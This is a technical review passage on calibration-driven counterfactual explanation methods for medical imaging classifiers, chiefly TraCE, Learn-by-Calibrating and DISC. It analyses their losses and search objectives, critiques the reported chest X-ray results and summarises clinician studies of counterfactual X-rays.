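2. Hold the intervals fixed, and adjust the predictor to bring more of the true values inside them.

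Suppose the 90% intervals contain 90% of the ages, and the predictor then improves until they contain 97%. The intervals are now too wide for 90%, so the next update of the interval estimator narrows them. Some ages fall outside again, and the predictor learns from those, because its loss is zero for any age safely inside its interval. In *Designing accurate emulators for scientific processes using calibration-driven deep models*, Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) contrast this with adversarial learning, where two networks compete.

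If both networks train on the same patients, the predictor may fit those patients better than new ones, and the intervals will then be too narrow for new patients. In the 2020 experiments, each network trained on a different half of the data. Thiagarajan and colleagues found that such a split improved results on test data in some cases.

Learn-by-Calibrating was designed mainly to make better predictions. The usual loss, squared error, works well when errors scatter evenly around the true value, but poorly when they are lopsided or include outliers. The 2020 version makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Its intervals can extend further on one side of the prediction than on the other, and it trains them for six levels between 10% and 99%. Thiagarajan and colleagues tested it on nine scientific problems, including a fusion simulation that takes hours to run but that a network can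 approximate quickly. On average, the share of variation it explained was about 4% higher than for ordinary deep networks and about 8% higher than for two methods based on decision trees.

The 2019 paper compared Learn-by-Calibrating with four other methods on eight standard datasets and found that it had the lowest prediction error and calibration error on all eight. The calibration result is less surprising because the training loss includes calibration error, measured at the same five levels as in the test. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that training with intervals helps.

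Thiagarajan and colleagues warn that these intervals do not correspond to any specific kind of uncertainty. An interval may be wide because similar patients differ in age, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model fits that part of the data badly. Neither training step constrains the interval estimator's output where there are no training data. A narrow interval is therefore weaker evidence than agreement within a good ensemble that an input resembles the training data.

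### From numbers to skin lesions

*Calibrating Healthcare AI* (Thiagarajan, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to classification and added a counterfactual search. The data were 10,015 images of skin lesions, each with one of seven diagnoses. An autoencoder compressed each image into ten numbers, which the predictor and the interval estimator used as input.

An interval can only contain numbers, so they converted the diagnoses into *logits*, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The correct class got a target logit of +1 and each of the other six got −2, which correspond to probabilities of about 77% and 4%. They trained the intervals for a level of 70%.

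The resulting classifier was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a network trained on the same codes with cross-entropy. Thiagarajan and colleagues also simulated a clinic in which an expert labels the cases the model is least sure of. When the expert labeled 10% of the cases, overall accuracy was 80%, compared with 74% for the cross-entropy network. This supports using the model's confidence to rank cases, but a model that ranks cases well can still be far too confident in its predictions.

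Their search starts from the query's code $z$ and looks for a new code $z'$ that minimises

$$\eta_1\lVert z-z'\rVert_2^2-\eta_2\,G(z')+\eta_3\,H(p(z'))$$

where $G$ is now the interval estimator rather than the decoder, $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p$, and the three $\eta$s are weights. As in CLUE, there is no target class. A user can reverse the sign of the entropy term to find images that make the predictor less sure.

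The minus sign before $G$ is odd, because it rewards wide intervals. Thiagarajan and colleagues explain that a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value. But a wide interval also means that the prediction may be far off, so the search favors predictions with low entropy and a large margin of error. The search was still useful. Some counterfactuals changed the corners of the image as well as the lesion, which revealed that the classifier was relying on irrelevant parts of the picture.

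### TraCE's autoencoder

TraCE gives the search a target class and reverses the sign of the width term. The manuscript, *TraCE* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2021), has a cover date of February 2021. The journal version, *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2022), appeared in January 2022. It describes a system with three parts: an autoencoder, a predictor with its interval estimator, and a search that uses all of these.

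The autoencoder compresses an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, 50,176 values in all, into a code of 100 numbers. It is a *Wasserstein autoencoder*, and training it involves three losses:

- The mean squared error penalises differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
- The maximum mean discrepancy compares the codes of the training images with random draws from a simple distribution chosen in advance, and is lowest when the two sets are distributed alike.
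- The structural similarity term rewards rebuilt images that have the same local patterns of brightness and contrast as the originals. It enters after the first 20 of 150 passes through the data, and Thiagarajan and colleagues found that it improved the rebuilt images.

The second loss matters most for the search. Without it, the codes of real X-rays could form separate clusters with empty space between them, and the decoder might turn a code from that space into nonsense. If the codes fill a simple, continuous region, the search can move through it gradually and is more likely to decode a plausible X-ray at each step.

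### Training the predictor and the interval estimator

The predictor $F$ takes the 100-number code and outputs a logit for each class. The interval estimator $G$ takes the same code and outputs a half-width for each logit. Both are fully connected networks. TraCE can also predict a continuous quantity such as a patient's age, which needs no conversion to logits.

A class label amounts to a probability of 1, which no finite logit can produce. Thiagarajan and colleagues therefore allow every wrong class a small probability and suggest 0.01. With two classes, the right one then has a probability of 0.99, and its logit must exceed the other by

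$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 4.6$$

Softmax depends only on this gap, so many pairs of logits give the same probabilities. The examples below use 4.6 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one.

Let $y_{ik}$ be the target logit of class $k$ for training image $i$, with prediction $\hat y_{ik}$ and half-width $\delta_{ik}$. With $F$ fixed, training adjusts $G$ to minimise the interval-calibration loss:

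$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\alpha-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat y_{ik}-\delta_{ik}\le y_{ik}\le \hat y_{ik}+\delta_{ik}\bigr]\right|$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the inner sum counts the images whose interval contains the target logit. The level $\alpha$ is 0.9. If the intervals for a class contain the target logit for 850 of 1,000 images, that class adds 0.05 to the loss.

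Then, with $G$ fixed, training adjusts $F$ to minimise a hinge loss, which is a loss that is zero once a condition holds by some margin:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\,(\hat y_{ik}-\delta_{ik})-y_{ik}+\tau\bigr)+\max\bigl(0,\,y_{ik}-(\hat y_{ik}+\delta_{ik})+\tau\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The margin $\tau$ is 0.05. An image incurs no penalty if its target logit lies inside the interval and at least 0.05 from either end. Otherwise, the penalty grows in proportion to how far the logit falls short of that margin. The two updates alternate until the losses converge.

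### Making the count differentiable

The published interval-calibration loss in TraCE counts the target logits that fall inside their intervals, and a network cannot learn from this count as written. Widening an interval slightly usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero. At the few widths where the count does change, it jumps and has no gradient.

Thiagarajan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019), in *Building Calibrated Deep Models via Uncertainty Matching with Auxiliary Interval Predictors*, the forerunner of Learn-by-Calibrating, give a solution. They replace the count with a smooth function, which for an interval of equal width on both sides is

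$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(c\,(y-\hat y+\delta)(\hat y+\delta-y)\bigr)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\bigl(c\,[\delta^2-(y-\hat y)^2]\bigr)$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $c$ is a large constant. The product in brackets is positive when $y$ lies inside the interval and negative when it lies outside. With a half-width of 0.8 and, for illustration, $c=10$, a prediction that misses by 0.5 counts as 0.98, and one that misses by 1.0 counts as 0.03. Widening the interval now raises the count gradually, and images whose $y$ lies near the edge of the interval have the most influence. A larger $c$ makes the count more exact but leaves fewer images with a useful gradient.

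TraCE presumably uses this function or a similar one, since it belongs to the same line of work. Anyone implementing the method from the printed formula has to add such a function.

### What the training losses leave open

Learn-by-Calibrating had another term that the published TraCE loss lacks. Its interval loss penalised the distance from the true value to each end of the interval, with a small weight $\lambda$. For an interval of equal width on both sides, the two penalties add up to

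$$\lambda\,\bigl|\hat y+\delta-y\bigr|+\lambda\,\bigl|y-(\hat y-\delta)\bigr|=2\lambda\,\max\bigl(\delta,\,|y-\hat y|\bigr)$$

The penalty is constant while the interval is too narrow to contain $y$, and it rises with $\delta$ once the interval is wider than necessary. It therefore ties the width of each interval to the size of the error in that case.

Without it, the calibration loss depends only on the average. An interval estimator could give enormous intervals to 90% of the X-rays and tiny ones to the other 10%, whatever their diagnoses, and still score perfectly. A network trained in small steps is unlikely to learn this solution. But TraCE's search relies on narrower intervals meaning safer predictions, and the loss doesn't require that.

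Calibrated intervals don't guarantee calibrated probabilities either. Suppose 100 X-rays have almost the same code, and 90 of them are labeled "abnormal". A calibrated classifier would give such an X-ray a 90% probability of being abnormal. Suppose $F$ instead outputs a logit of 4.35 for abnormal and 0.25 for normal, which a softmax converts to a probability of about 98%. If the intervals have half-widths of 0.3, both contain their targets of 4.6 and 0 for the 90 abnormal X-rays, and neither contains its target for the other 10. Coverage is therefore 90%, and the interval-calibration loss is zero.

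The hinge loss does not correct this. Moving the predictions towards the labels of the 10 normal X-rays would reduce the loss on those 10 but increase it by more on the other 90. Training with both losses therefore leaves a gap of 4.1 between the logits, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. The classifier is overconfident by 8 percentage points even though its intervals are perfectly calibrated. The confidence of a TraCE counterfactual comes from these probabilities, so it needs to be checked separately against real outcomes.

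### The search and its three weights

The search encodes the query as $z$, then looks for a code $z'$ that minimises

$$\eta_1\lVert z-z'\rVert_2^2+\eta_2\,L(\hat y,\delta,y')+\eta_3\,\delta,\qquad \hat y=F(z'),\quad \delta=G(z')$$

and the decoder turns the result into an X-ray. The first term keeps the counterfactual close to the query in latent space. The function $L$ is the same hinge loss as in training, with the target logit $y'$ in place of the label:

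$$L(\hat y,\delta,y')=\max\bigl(0,\,(\hat y-\delta)-y'+\tau\bigr)+\max\bigl(0,\,y'-(\hat y+\delta)+\tau\bigr)$$

One term penalises a prediction interval that does not contain the target, and the last term penalises the interval's width. For the main X-ray examples, Thiagarajan and colleagues set $\eta_2$ to 0.5 and $\eta_3$ to 0.2, and varied $\eta_1$ between 0.5 and 0.05.

Whether the search favours less uncertainty depends on the weights. The table gives the value of the search objective for three possible counterfactuals, assuming a single output with a target logit of 4.6 and no distance term.

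| Prediction | Half-width | Interval | Hinge loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 0.85 | 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.585 |
| 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 4.7 | 0 | 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34 |
| 4.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 to 5.4 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

The first two have the same prediction. The second is more uncertain but has a lower total loss, because its interval is wide enough to contain the target, which removes the hinge loss. While the target lies outside the interval, each extra unit of half-width lowers the hinge loss by 0.5 and raises the width term by 0.2, so the total loss falls by 0.3. The search starts to reduce uncertainty only once the target is inside the interval by the required margin, which happens at a half-width of 1.65 for a prediction of 3.0.

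The third counterfactual has the lowest objective value, so the objective favors reaching the target with a narrow interval when that is possible. From a prediction of 3.0 with a half-width of 1.65, the objective falls by 0.2 for every unit that the prediction rises while the half-width shrinks by the same amount. But the search can't set the two numbers separately, because it chooses only a code, and $F$ and $G$ determine the prediction and the width for that code. If widening the interval is easier than improving the prediction among nearby codes, the search will tend to widen the interval.

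In an extreme case, the hinge loss can be zero even though the counterfactual is invalid. Suppose the logit is −0.5 for abnormal and 0 for normal, which gives abnormal a probability of 38%. Increasing the half-width from 0.8 to 5.2 extends the interval up to 4.7, so that it contains the target, and reduces the cost from 2.335 to 1.04, but the classifier still classifies the X-ray as normal.

This happens because $\eta_2$ is larger than $\eta_3$. If $\eta_3$ were larger, widening the interval would not lower the loss even before the interval reached the target. Thiagarajan and colleagues describe the width term as a guard against trivial solutions with arbitrarily large intervals, which is a fair description given their weights. The skin-lesion search rewarded wide intervals everywhere, whereas TraCE rewards them only until they reach the target.

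The same thing can happen with ensembles. For comparison, Thiagarajan and colleagues also ran their search with a deep ensemble, using the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the members' logits. In place of the hinge loss and the width term, that search minimises

$$\frac{(y'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln\sigma^2$$

For a fixed mean, this expression falls as $\sigma$ grows until $\sigma$ equals the distance between the mean and the target. If the mean is 3.0 and the target is 4.6, the expression is lowest when $\sigma$ is 1.6, so the search can again lower it by increasing disagreement while the prediction is still below the target. The search by Schut and colleagues avoids this because it raises the target's probability and has no separate reward for a wide spread.

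### How distance limits confidence

Unlike Schut and colleagues' search, TraCE's has no confidence threshold, and the counterfactual's confidence depends on how the three terms balance. Suppose the prediction rises by $s$ for every unit of distance in latent space while the interval's width stays the same. At a distance $D$ from the query, one more small step reduces the hinge term at a rate of $\eta_2 s$ and increases the distance term at a rate of $2\eta_1D$. Unless the interval reaches the target first, the search stops when the two rates are equal:

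$$D=\frac{\eta_2\,s}{2\eta_1}$$

With $\eta_2$ at 0.5, cutting the distance weight $\eta_1$ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises this distance from $0.5s$ to $5s$, so the counterfactual can move up to ten times as far. A user who lowers $\eta_1$ step by step gets a series of X-rays that look progressively less like the query and more like the target class. Thiagarajan and colleagues chose their weights by trying different values on 500 random images.

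The search can stop before the class changes if the distance weight is high or the interval reaches the target too early. In the main X-ray comparison, about one in eight of TraCE's counterfactuals did not reach the target class.

### Which model TraCE explains

TraCE is a *training-based explainer*, meaning it needs a predictor trained specially for it. This predictor works from the codes of an autoencoder trained on suitable images, and TraCE also needs an estimate of the predictor's uncertainty. The counterfactuals explain this specially trained predictor. Wachter and colleagues' search, by contrast, needs only a finished model and its gradients.

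TraCE's counterfactuals show what its own predictor responds to, which may differ from what another classifier responds to. Suppose a hospital has bought a trained pneumonia classifier that reads X-rays directly and wants to know why it flagged a patient. The classifier might have used a faint scanner mark that TraCE's autoencoder loses when it compresses the image into 100 numbers. The hospital could train TraCE on its own X-rays and find a counterfactual for that patient, but TraCE's predictor would never receive the mark, so the counterfactual could not reveal that the bought classifier depends on it.

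The hospital could train TraCE's predictor to imitate the bought classifier's outputs instead of the radiologists' labels. The counterfactuals would then be informative wherever the imitation was good. But a search for unusual inputs can easily find ones on which the two models differ, so the hospital would have to decode each counterfactual and run the bought classifier on it. Even if both models gave the same answer, they might arrive at it in different ways.

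None of this is a problem if a developer uses TraCE's predictor as the diagnostic model, because the explanations are then about the model that makes the decisions. Thiagarajan and colleagues also say that the framework can work with other uncertainty estimators, so a developer could replace the interval estimator with an ensemble, though the ensemble's members would still have to be trained on the autoencoder's codes.

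### DISC: searching without the training data

An autoencoder needs training images, and for medical classifiers these are often private. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2021) introduces DISC (Deep Inversion for Synthesizing Counterfactuals), a method for users who have a trained classifier but neither its training data nor a generative model.

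DISC replaces the autoencoder with an image generator that has had no previous training, and fits it to one query at a time. One version uses a *deep image prior*, a convolutional network whose structure alone favours natural-looking images. The other uses an *implicit neural representation*, a network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. DISC adjusts the generator's weights until the image $x'$ that it produces minimises

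$$\lambda_1\sum_l d\bigl(\Psi_l(x'),\Psi_l(x)\bigr)+\lambda_2\,L_{\mathrm{mc}}(x')+\lambda_3\,L_{\mathrm{fc}}\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)$$

Here $\Psi_l$ denotes the features in layer $l$ of the classifier $f$, so the first term measures how close the two images are in those features. The last term penalises missing the target class. To avoid large, meaningless changes, DISC first adjusts only some of the generator's layers, then adjusts more of them while gradually lowering $\lambda_1$.

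The middle term is meant to keep the image realistic, and Thiagarajan and colleagues tried two versions of it. One requires a classifier that represents each class by a central point in its feature space and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centre. The term then steers the search towards an image more similar to the target class's centre than to the original class's. The other version uses a small extra network that predicts the classifier's loss on each image, so a high output suggests that the classifier is likely to be wrong.

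The error predictor is trained only to give the higher output to whichever of two images the classifier does worse on, so its outputs rank images but have no fixed scale. DISC therefore needs a reference value $s^*$, and the term is $|E(x')-s^*|$, where $E$ is the error predictor. In the version published at NeurIPS, Thiagarajan and colleagues set $s^*$ to the median output on held-out images. Because of the absolute value, DISC also penalises images with an unusually low predicted error. It searches for an image as difficult as a typical real one, whereas most methods that use uncertainty minimise it.

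One example starts from a face with missing pixels. Without the middle term, DISC produced an image that the classifier assigned to the target class, but the hole remained. With the error predictor, DISC filled the hole, because the predicted error is high for incomplete faces.

To measure the effect, Thiagarajan and colleagues turned 5,000 photographs of unsmiling celebrities into counterfactuals for "smiling". They then trained a second classifier on the real unsmiling faces and the counterfactuals, and compared its accuracy with the original classifier's on real test photographs. If the counterfactuals contained only noise that fooled the original classifier, the second one would learn little about real smiles. The second classifier was 26 percentage points less accurate than the original when the search used the implicit representation and no middle term, and 8 points less accurate when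 it used the error predictor. On skin lesions, the gap fell from 25 points to 11.

This is good evidence that the counterfactuals contain real features of the target class, because the test uses real photographs. The counterfactuals also moved further from the query, as they did in the ensemble search. On the faces, the pixel error between query and counterfactual doubled from 0.11 to 0.22, although the changes covered a smaller area, mostly around the mouth and cheeks. Thiagarajan and colleagues prefer large, concentrated changes because people can see them more easily.

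The version based on class centres added little in the example faces. Thiagarajan and colleagues suggest that distance from a centre reveals images very unlike the training data but misses smaller differences. An uncertainty measure can therefore work well for rejecting strange inputs but give a counterfactual search too little guidance.

DISC can run without the training data, but its best version needs an error predictor trained together with the classifier and a reference value taken from held-out images. A hospital that wants to share its classifier but keep its X-rays private could train the error predictor with it and release both, along with the reference value. An ordinary classifier comes with neither, and adding an error predictor later would require labelled images, which DISC's users are assumed not to have. With such a classifier, they could run only the version without the middle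 term, which had the 26-point gap on the faces.

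## What TraCE found in chest X-ray classifiers

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested TraCE on chest X-rays from the RSNA pneumonia detection challenge, a public collection of 30,000 images that six radiologists annotated. Half of the images show opacities, the cloudy white patches that appear in pneumonia and related conditions, and a quarter show no disease. The classifier had to tell these two groups apart, labeled "abnormal" and "normal". The remaining quarter belongs to neither group, so the classifier apparently never had to distinguish pneumonia from other diseases.

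For the main comparison, they took 500 X-rays that they had kept out of training and searched for a counterfactual for each, using TraCE and five other methods. All six methods searched the latent space of the same autoencoder. Thiagarajan and colleagues chose the weights so that each method moved about equally far in that space on average. The results therefore show how much confidence each method reached for roughly the same distance. The other methods work as follows:

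- The plain classifier trains with cross-entropy, and its search minimises the squared latent distance plus the cross-entropy for the target.
- Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, which discourages extreme confidence.
- UWCC (uncertainty-weighted confidence calibration) runs the classifier several times on each training image, with a random selection of its units switched off each time. If the predictions vary a lot, the loss pulls them towards 50/50.
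- Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off at random during the search, and treats the variation across five runs as the uncertainty.
- The ensemble consists of five separately trained classifiers.

Mixup and UWCC change only the training and use the same search as the plain classifier. Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble use the search based on the mean and variance of the logits.

### Results on 500 X-rays

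Besides validity and confidence, Thiagarajan and colleagues measured the share of pixels that changed, which they call sparsity. Their proximity score is the average latent distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training images, so it measures how familiar the counterfactual is and says nothing about its closeness to the query. The fifth score, realism, compares images by their features in a pre-trained image classifier:

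$$R=\max_j\frac{\lVert\psi_j-\psi_j^{K}\rVert_2}{\lVert\psi_j-\psi_g\rVert_2}$$

Here $\psi_g$ denotes the features of the counterfactual, $\psi_j$ those of real image $j$, and $\psi_j^K$ those of that image's $K$-th nearest real neighbour. A score above 1 means the counterfactual is closer to some real image than that image's $K$-th neighbour is. Higher is better for validity, confidence and realism, and lower is better for the other two.

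| Method | Validity | Confidence | Pixels changed | Proximity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.68 | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.30 | 4.59 | 1.16 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 0.69 ± 0.17 | 0.27 | 4.09 | 1.19 |
| UWCC | 0.79 | 0.75 ± 0.13 | 0.25 | 4.26 | 1.16 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.73 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 0.34 | 4.57 | 1.18 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.80 | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.29 | 3.68 | 1.21 |
| TraCE | 0.87 | 0.81 ± 0.12 | 0.23 | 3.73 | 1.33 |

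In the article's table, TraCE has the best score on every metric except proximity, where the ensemble is slightly ahead. The article's text differs a little from the table. It gives validities of 0.88 for TraCE and 0.69 for the plain classifier, and describes TraCE as better on every metric.

TraCE reached the target class for about 435 of the 500 X-rays, the ensemble for 400 and the plain classifier for 340. The gap between TraCE and the ensemble is about three times the sampling error for 500 images, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain it. The gap could still come from chance in training, because two networks trained on the same data can differ noticeably, and Thiagarajan and colleagues report only one set of results for each method.

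An average confidence of 0.81 is also modest compared with the threshold used by Schut and colleagues, whose search continues until the target's probability passes 0.99. TraCE's counterfactuals are confident only relative to those the other five methods produced under the same limit on distance.

The changed-pixel scores call for some caution. The published formula counts a pixel as changed if it differs from the query at all. But the decoder redraws the whole X-ray from 100 numbers, so almost every pixel should differ at least slightly, and the scores should be close to 1. Thiagarajan and colleagues must have rounded the pixel values or ignored small differences, and the scores depend on how they did it.

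### A better search or a better classifier

Each of the six methods explains its own classifier, so the table compares pairs of a classifier and a search. The plain classifier, mixup and UWCC use the same search, so the differences between them come from training alone. Validity rose from 0.68 with the plain classifier to 0.78 with mixup and 0.79 with UWCC. TraCE's gain over the plain classifier is 0.19, so changing only the training can produce a gain more than half that size.

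Running the plain search on TraCE's predictor would separate the effect of the training from that of the search. If validity stayed near 0.87, the training would explain the result, and the interval terms in the search would add little. Thiagarajan and colleagues do not report this experiment. Their comparison with the ensemble has a similar weakness, because the ensemble's search can lower its loss by increasing disagreement among its members. The ensemble might have done better with a search that only raised the target's probability.

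The confidence scores also come from the classifiers being explained. An overconfident classifier gives its counterfactuals higher confidence even if the images are no better, and TraCE's training can leave its predictor overconfident even when the intervals are calibrated. Mixup and UWCC deliberately limit confidence. Thiagarajan and colleagues report neither the accuracy nor the calibration error of the six classifiers, so we can't tell how much this affects the comparison. A separate classifier could have scored all 3,000 counterfactuals by the same standard.

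The confidence averages probably leave out the invalid counterfactuals, too. With two classes, an invalid counterfactual has a confidence of at most 0.5. If a fifth of the ensemble's counterfactuals are invalid and the average over all 500 is 0.72, the standard deviation must be at least 0.11, but the table gives 0.09. The figures would be consistent if the averages covered only the valid counterfactuals. In that case, they overstate the confidence a user can expect from any of the methods, probably most for the plain classifier, which failed most often.

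It is also unclear whether the validity and confidence scores apply to the finished images. TraCE's predictor takes only latent codes as input, and re-encoding a finished X-ray may give a somewhat different code and therefore a different prediction. Thiagarajan and colleagues do not describe re-encoding and classifying the finished X-rays, so the scores probably describe the codes. A doctor looking at a counterfactual needs to know the classifier's prediction for the image itself.

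### Changing a patient's age

TraCE can also target a numeric prediction. Thiagarajan and colleagues trained models to predict age from the X-rays of healthy people, chose 500 test subjects between 40 and 70, and searched for counterfactuals with a predicted age of 20. The score is the average error divided by the target, so lower is better. TraCE scored 0.16, the ensemble 0.45, UWCC 0.74, mixup 0.83, Monte Carlo dropout 1.44 and the plain model 2.49.

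By the published formula, TraCE missed the target age by 3.2 years on average, the ensemble by 9 and the plain model by 50. But if a model correctly estimated the age of a 55-year-old and the search then changed nothing, the score would be only 1.75. The plain search apparently did worse than no search, which suggests that something was wrong with that baseline.

The figures could also be percentages, since Thiagarajan and colleagues call the score a percentage error. In that case, every method came within half a year of the target and the differences hardly matter. TraCE's search makes this less likely, because little in it pushes the prediction closer to the target once the target is inside the prediction interval.

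TraCE's counterfactuals changed 5% of the pixels for age and 23% for diagnosis. One would expect an age difference of 20 to 50 years to show in more of the chest, so the age model may depend on a few small areas.

### Whiter lungs and a planted word

Thiagarajan and colleagues also generated a series of counterfactuals from the X-rays of each of 14 healthy patients by gradually lowering the weight on distance. As the probability of "abnormal" rose, the lungs filled with denser white clouds, while the patient's anatomy stayed the same.

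This is good evidence that opacity in the lungs raises the classifier's score, as it should. Thiagarajan and colleagues also conclude that the classifier had not learned a *shortcut*, but the images cannot establish that. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner. The search looks for the smallest change that reaches the target, so if the classifier uses both opacity and a scanner mark, the counterfactuals may show only the opacity. A faint mark could also affect the code without appearing in the decoded image.

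To test whether TraCE can expose a planted shortcut, the researchers wrote the word PNEUMONIA in the top left corner of every abnormal X-ray and retrained the autoencoder and the predictor on the altered images. When they searched for "abnormal" counterfactuals of normal X-rays, the changes appeared only in that corner. TraCE turned abnormal X-rays into normal ones mainly by removing the word.

The method changed the lungs in the first experiment, which had no added word, and changed the corner containing the word in this one, so the counterfactuals do respond to what the predictor has learned. But this shortcut was very easy to find. The word was conspicuous, always in the same place, and separated the two classes perfectly. It also appeared in a large share of the images, which made the autoencoder likely to store it in the code. Real shortcuts can be small, vary in position and occur in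 only some patients. Thiagarajan and colleagues show a handful of examples and give no detection rate. They did not try fainter words or words that appeared in only some abnormal X-rays.

### Adding signs of age or gender

Thiagarajan and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis model responds to signs of age. For each healthy patient $x$, they made one counterfactual, $x'_A$, with a predicted age of 70 and another, $x'_D$, with the diagnosis "abnormal". They then put both sets of changes into one image and measured how much the probability of "abnormal" rose compared with $x'_D$ alone.

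The published formulas for this contain a sign error. They define the changes as $\Delta_A=x-x'_A$ and $\Delta_D=x-x'_D$, and the combined image as $x+\Delta_A+\Delta_D$. If the counterfactual brightens a patch of lung by 0.2, then $\Delta_D$ is −0.2 there, and adding it to the query makes the patch darker. The combined image should be

$$x+(x'_A-x)+(x'_D-x)$$

The published images show the probability of "abnormal" rising, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formulas.

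Across 500 healthy patients, adding the signs of age raised the probability by 0.09 ± 0.08 on average. If the second figure is a standard deviation and the changes follow a bell curve, the probability stayed the same or fell for about one patient in eight. Thiagarajan and colleagues present the result as a correlation and say that its meaning depends on the disease. If doctors expect older patients to have more abnormal lungs, the correlation supports the model. If age is a distraction, the developers should retrain the model to ignore it.

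The age model was trained only on healthy people, so the increase can't be explained by it having learned to recognise old people by their pneumonia. But both models take the same 100-number code as input, and a change that makes a patient look older may also make the lungs look cloudier. The increase could then come from the cloudiness, without the diagnosis model using age at all. It could also be a side effect of adding two sets of changes, since nobody checked whether the combined images still looked like real X-rays.

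Repeating the test with signs of gender partly addresses this last concern. Changing women's X-rays to look male had no apparent effect on the diagnosis, so adding a second set of changes doesn't always raise the probability. This is weaker evidence than the result for age, though, because Thiagarajan and colleagues give four examples and no average.

### How doctors responded to counterfactual X-rays

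No clinicians judged TraCE's counterfactuals, but other researchers have shown doctors counterfactual X-rays made in different ways. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) used an autoencoder to explain a classifier already trained on seven chest X-ray datasets. The method produces a short looping video in which the feature behind a diagnosis gradually disappears. Two radiologists rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that each of 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong, was correct. They saw every prediction twice, once with the video and once with heatmaps that highlight important areas.

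A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. The videos raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points, a small but statistically significant difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by a non-significant 0.04 points, so the videos did not help them catch mistakes.

The results varied by disease. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports that for masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, an implanted device for giving drugs, for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious by showing the port shrinking. These results are promising but not conclusive, because the study used only 40 images per disease.

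The same study also produced a more realistic example than the planted word, a possible shortcut that nobody had added on purpose. One radiologist suspected from the explanations that the classifier was recognising pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier would do well on patients who already have a tube but could miss those who still need one. This remains a suspicion, since confirming it would require removing only the tube from the images and checking whether the prediction changed.

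*Explaining the black-box smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2023) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to explain a classifier that had already been trained. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The user supplies an X-ray and the probability the classifier should output, and the generator redraws the X-ray to match. Raising that probability step by step gives a series of images much like TraCE's.

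Singla and colleagues reported validity of 0.91 for an enlarged heart, 0.97 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.98 for oedema. They used a stricter test than TraCE, counting a counterfactual as valid only if the probability changed by more than 0.8, whereas TraCE's counterfactuals only had to change class. The figures are not directly comparable with TraCE's, because the diseases and images differ and nobody matched the distances.

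The paper also tests CycleGAN, a network that translates between normal and abnormal X-rays without using the classifier. Its images were the most realistic by the paper's measure, but they often failed to change the classifier's decision, with a validity of only 0.43 to 0.57.

In a survey, 12 radiology residents each judged explanations for six X-rays and rated how much they agreed that they understood how the system had reached its assessment. The average rating was 3.72 out of 5 with the GAN's counterfactuals and 3.14 with no explanation, a significant difference. Heatmaps averaged 3.31 and CycleGAN 3.24, neither significantly better than no explanation. According to the article's text, 57% of responses named the GAN's counterfactuals as the most helpful explanation, but its table gives an average of 0.24 for that question.

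These ratings measure how well the residents felt they understood the classifier. Nobody tested whether they could predict its output, and a feeling of understanding can be mistaken. In 23 of the responses to predictions without an explanation, residents said they understood the decision because it was correct, or assumed that the system reasoned as they did.

Some residents also noticed changes in image brightness or density that were unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier might be using these as shortcuts. But residents made the same comment equally often about CycleGAN's images, in 17 responses for each method, and CycleGAN never uses the classifier. The changes are therefore more likely to come from the image generators or their training data.

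Counterfactuals may also help laypeople. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) added a classifier's decisions to CycleGAN's training and used the resulting counterfactuals to explain a pneumonia classifier to people without medical training. Compared with two methods that highlight important areas of the image, the counterfactuals gave people a better mental model of the classifier and made them trust it more, though more trust is an advantage only if the classifier is reliable.

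More recent generators have improved on the images of 2022, though unevenly. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025), ophthalmology experts could hardly distinguish the counterfactuals from real retinal images. A diffusion model, guided by a classifier, generated the counterfactuals by removing noise in many small steps.

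In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 42 medical students and doctors diagnosed real X-rays more accurately than generated ones. When shown a real X-ray beside an altered version of it, they scored 67.4 on a scale where a correct and certain answer earns 100 and an undecided one earns 50. Generated X-rays can therefore still lack details that people need for a diagnosis, or contain faults that reveal they are generated. The study used a causal image generator for teaching, so its result concerns image quality, not a classifier's decisions.

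### Explaining one black box with another

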